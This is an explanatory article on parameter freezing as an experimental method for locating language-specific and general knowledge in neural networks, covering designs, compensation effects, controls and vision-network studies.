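# Parameter freezing as a test of which parts of a neural network hold language-specific and general knowledge

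## What freezing parameters means and what it is used to find out

Parameter freezing means holding some of a neural network's parameters at fixed values while training changes the rest. Engineers use it to reduce the computation needed for training and to keep a network that already works from changing too much. Researchers also use it as an experiment. For example, they might take a network trained mostly on English text, freeze one part, train the rest on Javanese, and test how well the network handles Javanese. From the result they infer which parts had to change and sometimes, with more risk of error, which parts hold knowledge of a particular language and which hold knowledge that serves every language. A 2014 study of vision networks made this design widely known, and researchers have since applied it to machine translation and large language models.

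### Parameters, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a very long formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), divides them into weights, which multiply a unit's inputs, and biases, which shift the result. The model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next (a token is a word or a piece of one). For every parameter, calculus yields the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope,

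θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, and then repeats the step on the next batch.

Pretraining is the long first run of this procedure, over billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained values and uses narrower data, such as questions paired with good answers. When the new data are raw text, for example in another language, this run is usually called continued pretraining. Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) described the sequence for translation models in *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a model on a large general corpus until it stopped improving, copied its final values into a new model, and trained that model on the new material. Freezing experiments mostly intervene in the last step.

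### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, a table of input embeddings turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part (FFN or MLP in many papers) works on each position separately.

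Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ (everything that the components of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h(0) is the initial embedding. Components have no other channel between them, so a late layer receives the accumulated output of all the earlier ones. An experimenter who freezes a late layer and trains the early layers has therefore fixed what that layer does to its input, but not the input.

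A table of output embeddings sits at the top of the stack, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final vector by each token's row to get that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, use the same table for input and output, so Han, Song and Park (2026) had to treat Qwen's two sets of embeddings as one component in *A Deafening Silence*.

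Translation models usually have two stacks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors. The decoder produces the translation token by token, using those vectors through an additional attention layer (cross-attention). Thompson and colleagues worked with an older type of model that has the same two parts but is built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama have only the decoder.

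Most of the early vision experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image and record where the image matches each grid's pattern. Later layers do the same to those records, and the last layers assign a label. The first layer tends to learn to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever photographs the network trains on. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (Magill, Qureshi and de Haan, 2018) gives this as the standard example of a general layer.

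### Freezing, stated exactly

Freezing splits the parameters θ into a frozen set F and a trainable set T. Write F₀ and T₀ for the values that the two sets had before the new training. The task is then to

minimise L_new(F₀, T) over T, starting from T = T₀,

where L_new is the loss on the new data. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case in which F is empty. Each training step moves T against its gradient and leaves F where it was. (This takes some care in practice. The common optimiser AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the gradient, so a programmer who merely sets the gradients of F to zero has not frozen F.)

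Frozen parameters go on computing. They also go on passing gradients back to the parts below them, which is less obvious. Take a network of just two layers, y = B·A·x, where the matrix A acts first on the input x and the matrix B acts second. Freeze B and train A. The gradient for A is

∂L/∂A = Bᵀ · (∂L/∂y) · xᵀ,

and B appears in it. The frozen layer helps to decide in which direction the layer beneath it moves. Thompson and colleagues met the practical consequence: when they froze the encoder of a translation model, the source embeddings seemed to adapt until they produced vectors that the unchanged encoder could use.

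Freezing differs from ablation, in which the experimenter removes or damages a component of a finished model, so that it contributes nothing or only noise, to see what the model can no longer do. A frozen component stops learning but otherwise contributes as it did before. Even a network with every parameter frozen can take on some new tasks, because a few worked examples in the prompt change what it computes without changing any weight. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as in-context learning.

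### The experimental designs

Most studies use one of two designs, and Thompson and colleagues ran both side by side. The experimenter either freezes one component and trains all the others, or trains one component and freezes all the others. Let S(T) be the score on the new task after training only the components in T. Each experiment needs two reference runs, which give S(none), the score without any adaptation, and S(all), the score after full fine-tuning. For a component c, S(all) − S(all but c) is the score lost by freezing c, and S(c only) − S(none) is the score gained by training c alone.

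The experimenter chooses how to divide the network into components. Thompson and colleagues divided theirs into five: source embeddings, encoder, decoder (including attention), target embeddings and output layer. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) used four components when it applied the method to a transformer that had learned Czech–English translation and was then trained on Estonian–English.

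The designs also differ in the values that the frozen parameters hold. Usually these are pretrained values, and the experiment tests how well earlier learning serves the new task without further training. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) instead froze components at random values and trained the rest of a Turkish–English translation model from scratch. A random component holds no learned knowledge, but it still transforms its input in ways that the trainable parts can use. When Bogoychev replaced the random matrices with diagonal ones, which transform their input far less, the models got worse. Bogoychev calls a component "essential" if the model can perform well when only that component is trained and the others stay random. Most readers would take "essential" to mean that the model cannot perform well unless the component is trained, but testing that requires freezing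 the component and training the rest.

In their 2014 vision study, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first few layers from a trained network, froze them, and started all the later layers from random values.

In large language models, the frozen unit is often a range of layers. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) trained the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on Javanese and Sundanese while unfreezing only the first k layers, only the last k, or k divided equally between the two ends. They raised k in steps until it covered the whole model. They trained the embeddings with the front layers and the output layer with the rear ones, so these sweeps do not isolate the layers completely. Selective freezing is also used in engineering. *Enemray* (2026), a project on language models for Hassaniya Arabic, restricts continued pretraining to the first ten and last two layers of a 42-layer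 decoder. It trains those twelve layers with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, so the original weights stay frozen even there.

The smallest unit that can be frozen is a single weight. Optimisers in the Adam family keep a running measure of how large each weight's recent gradients have been, and Han and colleagues used this measure to choose which weights to freeze. The band of weights with the lowest values contained 74–86% of the output embeddings but at most 1.4% of the body of the network. Freezing most of one component is hardly comparable to freezing a small fraction of another, so they added matched controls, which are runs that freeze the same number of parameters elsewhere.

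### Measures

- Accuracy is the percentage of test items that the model gets right.
- Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower is better: if the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.44, the perplexity at that token is 1/0.44, or about 2.3.
- BLEU scores a translation by the share of its words and short word sequences that also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short; papers usually report it from 0 to 100.
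- chrF does something similar with sequences of characters, and also counts how much of the human translation the machine's version recovers, so a correct stem with a wrong ending still earns credit.

BLEU depends heavily on how the software divides text into words, and it works less well for languages whose words take many forms. Jurafsky and Martin consider such overlap scores most suitable for judging changes to a single system and poor at comparing very different systems. Freezing experiments mostly compare versions of a single system, so this second weakness affects them less.

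A score on the new task measures acquisition. Whether the model can still do what it did before is a separate matter, retention, and it needs its own test data. Han and colleagues measure both with the loss:

learn = L_before(new data) − L_after(new data)

forget = average over the old domains of [L_after − L_before].

Freezing a component can leave the first of these unchanged and greatly reduce the second, so a paper that reports only one gives an incomplete result.

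### What "specific" and "general" can mean

Magill and colleagues call a layer general if it can be used in networks trained on a variety of tasks. The definition is sound, but it doesn't specify the tasks, and researchers often use "specific" and "general" with different sets of tasks in mind.

Some papers call knowledge language-specific if it belongs to one human language or a few related ones, as spelling, vocabulary and word endings do, and general if it is useful in any language. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes this distinction. In its experiments, zeroing a random 20% of a translation model's "general" neurons lowered the score of every language pair by about 15 to 20 BLEU. Zeroing half of the neurons assigned to one pair badly hurt translation for that pair and barely affected the others.

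Other authors use the distinction to separate command of language from factual knowledge and reasoning. Next-token prediction teaches all of these together. Continuing "The room wasn't just big, it was…" requires knowing which English words are stronger than "big", while continuing "The square root of 4 is…" requires some arithmetic. This distinction overlaps with the one between knowledge of a single language and knowledge shared across languages, but they are not the same. The ability to work out who did what to whom in any language is shared across languages, yet it is still part of command of language. Salim and colleagues rely on both distinctions when they propose that a new language requires new "linguistic interfaces" and leaves conceptual knowledge in place.

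Another distinction is between text and other kinds of input, such as images or sound. A component is general in this sense if a network can learn it from prose and then use it for photographs. This distinction is easily confused with the first, as speech recognition shows. Thompson and colleagues note that engineers who move a recogniser to a new language usually freeze the lower, acoustic layers and update only the upper ones. Those lower layers are general across human languages but highly specific to sound.

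### Three questions

Researchers can ask three questions about a trained network: where its knowledge lies now, which parts must change for it to learn a new task, and which parts could learn the task if the others stayed fixed. Authors easily confuse these questions, partly because "modular" is a natural word for a tidy answer to any of them.

In terms of where knowledge is currently stored, a network is modular if a small set of its parameters holds, say, Korean and nothing else. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) requires such a set to be necessary and sufficient for the knowledge, and specific to it, so that removing the set leaves other knowledge intact. The paper finds such sets for single facts, but each set is tied to a particular task, and the same fact can depend on different parameters in a different task. The evidence comes from intervening on a trained model without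 training it further.

If a network were modular in what must change, freezing one particular component would block the new learning, while freezing an equal number of parameters anywhere else would barely affect it. If it were modular in what could change, training one component alone would bring the model close to the result of full fine-tuning, and training other components of similar size would not.

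Results from Thompson and colleagues show that whether a component can adapt to a new task, whether it has to, and what knowledge it stores are separate questions. They adapted a German–English model to patent abstracts. Freezing the encoder lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, the largest loss from freezing any single component. Training only the encoder raised the score by 20.1 BLEU, 3.8 less than training the whole model. The encoder could therefore do most of the adapting but hardly needed to, because the other components compensated when it was frozen. The model's source embeddings contain only vectors for German tokens, so they are language-specific by construction, yet freezing them also lowered the score by less than 1 BLEU. The new task was still in German, and a new source language would be a harder test of the embeddings. Even so, a small loss from freezing a component is not evidence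 that it holds general knowledge.

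## What a freezing result does and does not imply

A network with only two weights is enough to show why a small loss from freezing proves so little. Let its output be

y = w₂ · w₁ · x,

where x is a single number, w₁ is the first layer and w₂ the second. Pretraining has left w₁ at 2 and w₂ at 3, so the network computes 6x. A new task now wants 12x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

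L = ½ (12 − w₂w₁)²,

which starts at 18 and reaches zero for any two weights whose product is 12.

### Compensation

With w₁ frozen, gradient descent moves w₂ from 3 to 6, and the network computes 12x. With w₂ frozen, w₁ moves from 2 to 4, and the network again computes 12x. An experimenter who froze only w₁ might report that the second layer learns the new task, and one who froze only w₂ might report that the first layer does. Each run establishes that a solution exists with one weight at its old value, but neither locates the change, because the trainable weight compensates by making whatever change the frozen one would otherwise have made. Thompson and colleagues also inferred compensation in their translation models.

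Training both weights gives yet another answer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduced a larger linear network to this same two-weight case and found that small gradient steps leave the difference between the squared weights unchanged. If e is the remaining error, 12 − w₂w₁, gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂e and w₂ in proportion to w₁e, so w₁² and w₂² grow at the same rate, proportional to 2w₁w₂e. Here w₂² − w₁² starts at 9 − 4 = 5. The only positive weights with that difference and a product of 12 are w₁ ≈ 3.12 and w₂ ≈ 3.84, so full training splits the change between the layers.

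Even the split depends on the optimiser. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) derives the corresponding constant for layers with different learning rates. This constant implies that if w₂ has ten times the learning rate of w₁, the weights end near 5.05 and 2.38. Freezing w₁ is equivalent to setting its learning rate to zero.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a test in which they knew the right location in advance. They took an image classifier with three blocks and a last layer, added random noise to the weights of one part, and then trained one part at a time with everything else frozen. Training the damaged part always brought accuracy back to about 92%. When the noise was in any of the three blocks, training any other single part gave at most 68.8%. But when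 the noise was in the last layer, training the third block alone gave 92.0% and training the last layer gave 91.8%, so nobody could have told from those two scores which part was damaged.

How well the trainable parts can compensate for a frozen component also depends on their size. Bogoychev's large Turkish–English model lost 2.0 BLEU when its attention stayed frozen, and 3.1 BLEU when the feed-forward layers were also a quarter as wide. The loss from freezing a component therefore depends partly on the rest of the network.

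### Why the costs do not add up

Freezing either w₁ or w₂ alone does not hurt training, but freezing both prevents any learning, so the network still computes 6x and the loss stays at 18.

The same thing happens in a real transformer. Bogoychev found that freezing attention lowered the BLEU score by 2.0 and freezing the feed-forward layers lowered it by 1.1. These losses add up to 3.1, but freezing both together lowered the score by 19.9, from a baseline of 24.3, even though the embeddings could still learn.

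The drops in performance from freezing different parts can also overlap. If a task needs changes in two layers at once, freezing either layer blocks it, and freezing both adds little. In both situations it makes no sense to say that one component accounts for 30% of the learning and another for 50%. Han and colleagues, who use freezing to find the causes of forgetting, warn that the shares they measure for whole modules do not divide the total into separate parts. A full account would need a run for every combination of frozen and trainable parts. With five components, the number that Thompson and colleagues used, there are 32 combinations. Freezing each component alone, training each alone and running the two references covers 12 of them.

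### Input drift

Freezing w₂ did not preserve the network's correct output for the old task, which was 6x. After the run with w₂ frozen, the second layer still multiplies its input by 3, but its input is now 4x instead of 2x, so the network outputs 12x.

This input drift and the compensation described above are the same event, measured on different tasks. The first layer could make up for the frozen second layer only by altering what the second layer receives. (In this example the two tasks want different answers to the same x, so no solution could satisfy both. Old and new inputs usually differ in a real network, and much of the damage is then avoidable in principle.)

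A fall in the old score therefore does not show that the old ability was stored in the parts that were free to change. In the example, the ability to compute 6x depended on both weights together.

According to Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, a frozen group's computation stays fixed for the same external inputs if no path leads into it from a trainable parameter. Freezing w₁ meets this condition because no parameter comes before it. A frozen transformer layer usually doesn't, because trainable layers below it write to the residual stream that it reads. Aguilar also measured the effect of such paths in an image classifier by comparing results with the paths cut and with them left open.

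### When a frozen layer does block learning

Some failures do show that a component has to change. Give the network two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let its first layer compute

h = 2x₁ + 0·x₂,

with an output of 3h. The old task never needed x₂, so the first layer ignores it. The new task wants 6x₁ + 6x₂.

If the experimenter freezes the first layer, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give h = 2. The later layers receive the same number in both cases, so they must return the same answer, no matter how many there are or how long they train. The correct answer is 6 for one input and 12 for the other, so the best compromise is 9, which is wrong by 3 both times. If the experimenter instead freezes the second layer and trains the first, the first layer's weights become 2 and 2, and the network solves the task.

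Suppose a frozen layer f gives f(x) = f(x′), but the new task requires different answers for x and x′. No setting of the trainable layers after f can compensate, because any function g they compute from f's output gives g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)).

Lee and colleagues prove two related results for two-layer networks. If an invertible transformation, such as a change in brightness, alters the inputs but not the correct answers, some new first layer always solves the task, but in certain cases no new last layer does. If instead the inputs stay the same and the answers are all multiplied by a constant, a new last layer always works, but a new first layer may not. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which turns negative numbers into zero. If, for example, the frozen last layer then multiplies by positive weights only, its output is never negative, so no new first layer can make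 the network produce negative answers.

Ordinary pretraining can create this kind of obstacle. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, studied deep networks without ReLU that learn a single linear task from weights near zero. In the idealised case, the first layer ends up passing on only the combination of inputs that this task used. If an experimenter freezes that layer, the network can rescale its old answer but can learn nothing else, even with more data. For example, it could go from 6x to 12x, but it could not start using x₂.

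This argument is harder to make for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different internal vectors, and that training preserves this property. A frozen early layer of a language model therefore shouldn't discard a distinction completely, as h discards x₂. It can still make the distinction so faint that the trainable layers fail to use it, but that is a weaker obstacle.

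### When training merely became harder

Go back to the network with one input and suppose that the frozen first weight is 0.01 instead of 2. No information is missing, because w₂ = 1200 gives exactly 12x. But a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by

1 − ηw₁².

With w₁ = 2 and η = 0.25 this factor is zero, and one step solves the task. With w₁ = 0.01 the factor is 0.999975, and a thousand steps remove only about 2.5% of the error. An experimenter who stopped there would record a failure that looks just like one caused by the first layer ignoring x₂.

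Further training can help distinguish poor optimisation from information lost in the frozen layer. Longer runs or a better learning rate help when optimisation was the problem (at a learning rate of 10,000, this example would again finish in one step), but they cannot help when the frozen layer has merged inputs that the task needs to separate. An improvement after retuning rules out complete information loss. Continued failure is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the right settings.

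The experiments by Shachaf and colleagues fall near this boundary. Their starting weights were small but did not strictly satisfy the theorem's condition, so the frozen layer probably still passed on a little of what the new task needed. Learning failed anyway, which they attribute to a badly conditioned problem, in which the loss is so much flatter in some directions than in others that gradient descent makes little progress along the flat ones.

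### Combining the two designs

Running both designs on a component can show more about it than running either one alone. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each combination of results supports, assuming the runs were well tuned.

| | Training it alone gains much | Training it alone gains little |
|---|---|---|
| **Freezing it costs much** | The new task requires this component to change, and changing it is enough. | The task requires it to change together with something else. |
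| **Freezing it costs little** | It can make the change, but the other components can make it too. | The other components can make the change without it, and it cannot make the change alone. |

Both weights in the 12x example belong in the lower left cell, as does the encoder that Thompson and colleagues adapted to German patents. The first layer that did not pass on x₂ belongs in the upper left. We get an example of the upper right by adding a ReLU after that first layer and making −6x₂ the new task's target for positive x₂. The first layer must start to pass on x₂ and the last weight must become negative, so training either one alone does not solve the task.

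The lower right cell is the easiest to misread. In the task with target 6x₁ + 6x₂, the second layer falls in this cell because freezing it does no harm and training it alone barely helps. Yet the whole answer passes through that layer's weight of 3, and removing the layer would leave the network with no output.

None of the four conclusions concerns where the network stored anything before the new training. Success in training one component is especially easy to misread as evidence of that. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, taught language models personal details about invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a different 5% of the weights, drawn at random from most of the model, and let text about that group update only those weights. Ordinary text in the same run had no such restriction. The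 models learned enough for the team to build test sets of 200 people for each of four kinds of detail. The details were stored in those randomly chosen weights because the text about each group could update no others.

Locating existing knowledge doesn't reliably predict where an edit will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly a tracing method linked a fact to a layer with how well researchers could alter the fact by editing that layer. The tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited. The components a task depends on can also change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of two language models and found that these components shifted substantially, more in attention than in the feed-forward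 layers. This happened even on a task that one of the models already performed with over 85% accuracy. An experimenter who freezes everything except the components identified before training may therefore freeze parts that the task would have come to depend on.

### Why an unchanged component need not hold general knowledge

If a model learns Javanese just as well with a component frozen, that component may hold knowledge common to all languages, but the result could also have a more mundane explanation.

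A component that can be frozen without hurting performance may be unused. If a weight's input is always zero, for example, freezing the weight has no effect, whatever its value. Ablation would reveal this, because removing the weight would also have no effect.

Or the component may be in constant use but replaceable. In the 12x example, w₂ kept its value of 3 while the network learned the new task. Had it been frozen at 5 instead, w₁ would have settled at 2.4 and the network would have done just as well, so the particular value w₂ got from pretraining did not matter to the result. Ablation does not reveal this, because setting w₂ to zero destroys the output. Feed-forward layers in a transformer can also be largely replaceable. In Bogoychev's experiment, freezing them at random values lowered the score by only 1.1 BLEU.

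A better test compares a component frozen at its pretrained values with the same component frozen at random values, with the rest of the network trained equally well in both runs. If the pretrained values give better results, they contain something useful for the new task. To conclude that this knowledge is general across languages, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison on languages that differ in vocabulary, script and grammar.

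### Controls

Freezing a large component leaves fewer parameters to train, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the component's role. A matched control can reveal this. Such controls also matter when the aim is to protect old abilities, as Aguilar's results on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model show. With attention frozen, accuracy on the old tasks was 0.356. Freezing a selected 35.2% of the feed-forward weights as well raised it to 0.502, while freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights instead raised it to 0.426. Almost half of the gain therefore came from the number of weights frozen rather than from how they were selected. Aguilar also notes that freezing a given share of single weights is not equivalent to freezing the same share of whole neurons, since the constraints differ.

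Matching adapters means equalising their total size. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared adapters in all 32 layers of a language model with adapters in only eight. To control for size, they made the adapters in the eight layers four times as large in one run, and those in the 32 layers a quarter of the size in another. The main patterns largely remained.

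A more demanding check is to train the opposite layers. If the hypothesis is that the early layers must learn a new vocabulary, the experimenter should also train an equal number of late layers and show that this works less well. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) uses this design on a robot controller by freezing the same number of neurons in one subnetwork or another, in runs that share a random seed. Adding a task that should favor the late layers makes the check stronger still. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that early layers learned new words better than late layers did, by 20.9 percentage points, whereas late layers were the best place to learn new facts. If early layers were simply easier to train, they would have done better on both tasks.

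Each condition also needs its own learning rate. In the two-weight network, the curvature of the loss is w₁² = 4 when w₁ is frozen and w₂² = 9 when w₂ is frozen. At a learning rate of 0.25, training solves the task in one step with w₁ frozen. With w₂ frozen, each step multiplies the error by −1.25, so training diverges, as it also does when both weights are trained. A study that used 0.25 for every condition would therefore report that only the second layer can learn the task and that freezing the first layer works better than full fine-tuning, when both results are due to the choice of learning rate.

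This is a practical problem for methods that freeze the original weights. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best learning rate for low-rank adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts and at first found full fine-tuning 2–3 points ahead of adapters. The gap closed when they used the same search to choose both learning rates, which they tried only for their encoder model. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 papers on low-rank adapters and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten such methods properly, the best scores were within 1–2% of one another. A similar dispute about learning rates arose over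 experiments that train only a new input layer around a frozen language model.

Models with frozen components can take longer to converge, so giving every model the same number of training passes can be unfair. Bogoychev's full model converged in 19 passes through the data, while models with one frozen component took 23 to 26. Stopping every run at 19 would have exaggerated the harm from freezing. A fairer comparison gives every model the same data, tuning effort and stopping rule, with enough time to meet that rule. If the experiment tests when a component must learn, the runs should also share their earlier training. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) freezes layers at different points in training, continues each run from the saved state with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data order, and compares it with a run that never freezes them.

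One run per condition is not enough. In one of Han and colleagues' settings, the benefit of a single intervention ranged from 4.6% to 46.6% over six random seeds. Many freezing papers also rely on finding that a freeze made no difference, but failing to detect a difference is poor evidence that none exists. Alderete and colleagues use a stricter standard, an equivalence test. The researcher decides beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

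Finally, the experimenter has to measure both acquisition and retention. In the example, freezing both weights preserves the old task perfectly but prevents the network from learning the new one, while freezing only w₂ lets it learn the new task perfectly but ruins the old one. An acquisition score can also hide the difference between repeating what was in the training examples and applying it elsewhere. When Ramnauth and Scassellati taught a model new words by training only its early layers, it scored 97.2% on direct and reworded questions, against 99.7% when they trained adapters in all layers. On questions that required using the words in new ways, it scored 44.3 points lower than the all-layer version, but it was much better at not applying a new meaning where it didn't belong, with 68.0% correct against 39.7%.

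## Freezing layers and modules of vision networks

Freezing became a standard experiment through a study of image classifiers, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The first layer of these networks detects edges, and each unit in the last layer corresponds to one class of object. Yosinski and colleagues reasoned that the layers must change from general to specific somewhere in between, and they tried to find where. They called a layer "general" if a second classification task could use it as well as the first one did, a meaning unrelated to languages. The paper is usually cited for the rule that early layers are general and late layers specific, although its own results limit that rule.

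### Copying and freezing the first layers

Yosinski et al. (2014) used ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They divided the classes at random into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, gave the later layers random values, and trained those later layers on B. They called the network with three copied layers A3B. If A3B does as well on B as a network trained only on B, its first three layers are general, at least with respect to B. They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7, and did the same with layers copied from network B and trained on A.

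A poor score for A3B could have more than one cause, so they also trained three comparison networks for each n:

- In B3B, the same-task control, the frozen layers come from network B itself, and the new later layers train on B again.
- B3B+ is the same, except that the copied layers train too.
- A3B+ is the transfer network with its copied layers free to train.

The original networks classified 62.5% of the test photographs correctly. The table shows how the frozen networks compared.

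| Layers copied and frozen | Same task (BnB) | New task (AnB) | Main cause of the loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Layers had adapted to each other |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Layers had adapted to each other |
| 6 | Nearly back to 62.5% | Clear loss | Layers too specific to A |
| 7 | Nearly back to 62.5% | About 8 points lost | Layers too specific to A |

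### Layers that had adapted to each other

The same-task losses in the middle of the network were surprising. The five frozen layers in B5B hold enough information to reach 62.5%, because network B reached it with those same layers before the experimenters replaced its upper layers with random numbers. When gradient descent could change only the upper layers, it failed to find the old solution or another as good. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to "fragile co-adaptation". In the original run, neighbouring layers changed together and came to depend on each other's details, and training the upper ones alone does not recreate that fit. When only one or two layers remain to relearn, the problem is easy enough that the loss almost disappears.

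In the control, B5B, the loss comes only from splitting layers that had adapted to each other. In A5B, it also comes from features that suit A better than B. Without the control, a researcher would have concluded that layers 4 and 5 were already quite specific to the classes in A, when most of the loss there came from splitting the layers.

Subtracting one loss from the other assumes that splitting the network reduces performance as much with A's layers as with B's, which is not guaranteed. There were also few measurements, because each network took nine and a half days to train. Most later studies start the trainable layers from their pretrained values instead of randomising them, so at the start of training the frozen layers are still paired with the layers they were trained with. Losses from broken co-adaptation should therefore be smaller in these studies, though they may not disappear.

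Letting the copied layers train removed the same-task loss. On the new task, the A*n*B+ networks beat networks trained on B from scratch by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the A*n*B+ networks also beat the B*n*B+ networks, which trained for just as long, by 1.4% and 1.7% respectively. Layers 6 and 7 were too specific to freeze without loss but were still a better starting point for the new task than random values, so a layer that has to change may still contain a good deal that a new task can use.

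How general a layer looks also depends on the pair of tasks. A random split puts about half of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat on each side, so features that help with A's cats will often help with B's. When the team instead put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the drop in accuracy with seven frozen layers grew from 8 to 25 percentage points. Frozen layers from the distant task still worked better than frozen random layers. Even one or two random layers lowered accuracy sharply, and with three or more the network scored near chance, though the team noted that other training settings might have given better results.

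Magill and colleagues repeated the protocol on much smaller networks, which learned to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box. Moving the charge gives a new task. They divided the error of the transfer network by the error of the same-task control, so a perfectly general layer would score 1. The first two of four layers scored around 5, which was within the spread between runs, and the fourth scored about 100,000. The third layer's score depended on the network's width, falling from about 64 with 8 units per layer to 18 with 16. A second method, which needs no freezing, counts how many dimensions the layers of networks trained on different tasks share, and it gave similar results. The agreement between two such different methods supports the rule well in this setting, but the third layer shows that depth alone does not determine whether a layer is general.

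### Late layers that hardly needed to learn

If late layers are specific to a task, one might expect the task to depend heavily on their learned weights. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* by reverting layers instead of freezing them. They trained a whole network, reset one layer to its initial random values, and measured accuracy without retraining.

In a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, reverting the first layer to its initial weights ruined the classifier, but reverting any other layer did almost no harm. The convolutional network VGG showed a similar pattern on small colour photographs, with sensitive layers near the input and robust ones near the output. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether reverting them would do harm.

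Replacing any layer of the digit network with new random values reduced the network to guessing, even where the layer's original random values worked well. Neither set of values contains anything learned from the data, so the other layers had probably adapted to the original values during training. This would be the dependence that Yosinski and colleagues found between neighbouring layers, except that here one of the layers did not need to change from its original values.

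In residual networks (ResNets), by contrast, the sensitive blocks were spread through the whole depth, typically at points where the network changes the size of its internal image. Even giving many of the other blocks fresh random values did little harm. Most ResNet blocks add their output to a running total, as transformer layers do, and this probably explains the result, because the total carries most of the information past the randomized blocks.

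Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with every block except the first in each stage frozen at its random starting values, and compared this with deleting the same blocks. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Network and dataset | All blocks trained | Blocks frozen at random values | Blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
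| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Deleting the blocks gives both networks the same error because it leaves the same small network. In the deeper ResNet on ImageNet, keeping the frozen random blocks gave clearly lower error than deleting them. In the shallower one, keeping them gave higher error, so the trainable blocks either used part of their capacity to compensate for them or failed to compensate.

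These results are compatible with late layers being specific, but "specific" may describe a layer's output rather than its own weights. Yosinski and colleagues measured whether another task could use a layer's output. That output depends on all the layers below it, so a late layer with nearly random weights can still produce highly task-specific features if the layers below it are trained. Specific output is therefore poor evidence that the layer's own weights hold specific knowledge. More layers could be reset to their starting values in wider networks, and fewer could be on harder tasks.

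Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, went further and froze every ordinary weight of a convolutional network at random values. They trained only the parameters of BatchNorm, a step that rescales each feature z to

γ · (z − mean) / spread + β,

where γ and β are two trainable numbers per feature. Training could thus amplify, shift or silence random features but could not alter how any feature responded to the image. The networks still performed surprisingly well for such a severe restriction, in part because training learned to disable about a third of the features.

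This differs from the near-chance results that Yosinski and colleagues got from three random layers, which had nothing in them to train. Frankle and colleagues could adjust the strength of each random feature at every depth where BatchNorm occurred. Random features seem to be far more useful when training can select among them, although the two studies also used different networks. A network like Frankle and colleagues' can classify images without learned edge detectors in its first layer. The result shows only that a very small component could take on much of the task if the rest stayed fixed.

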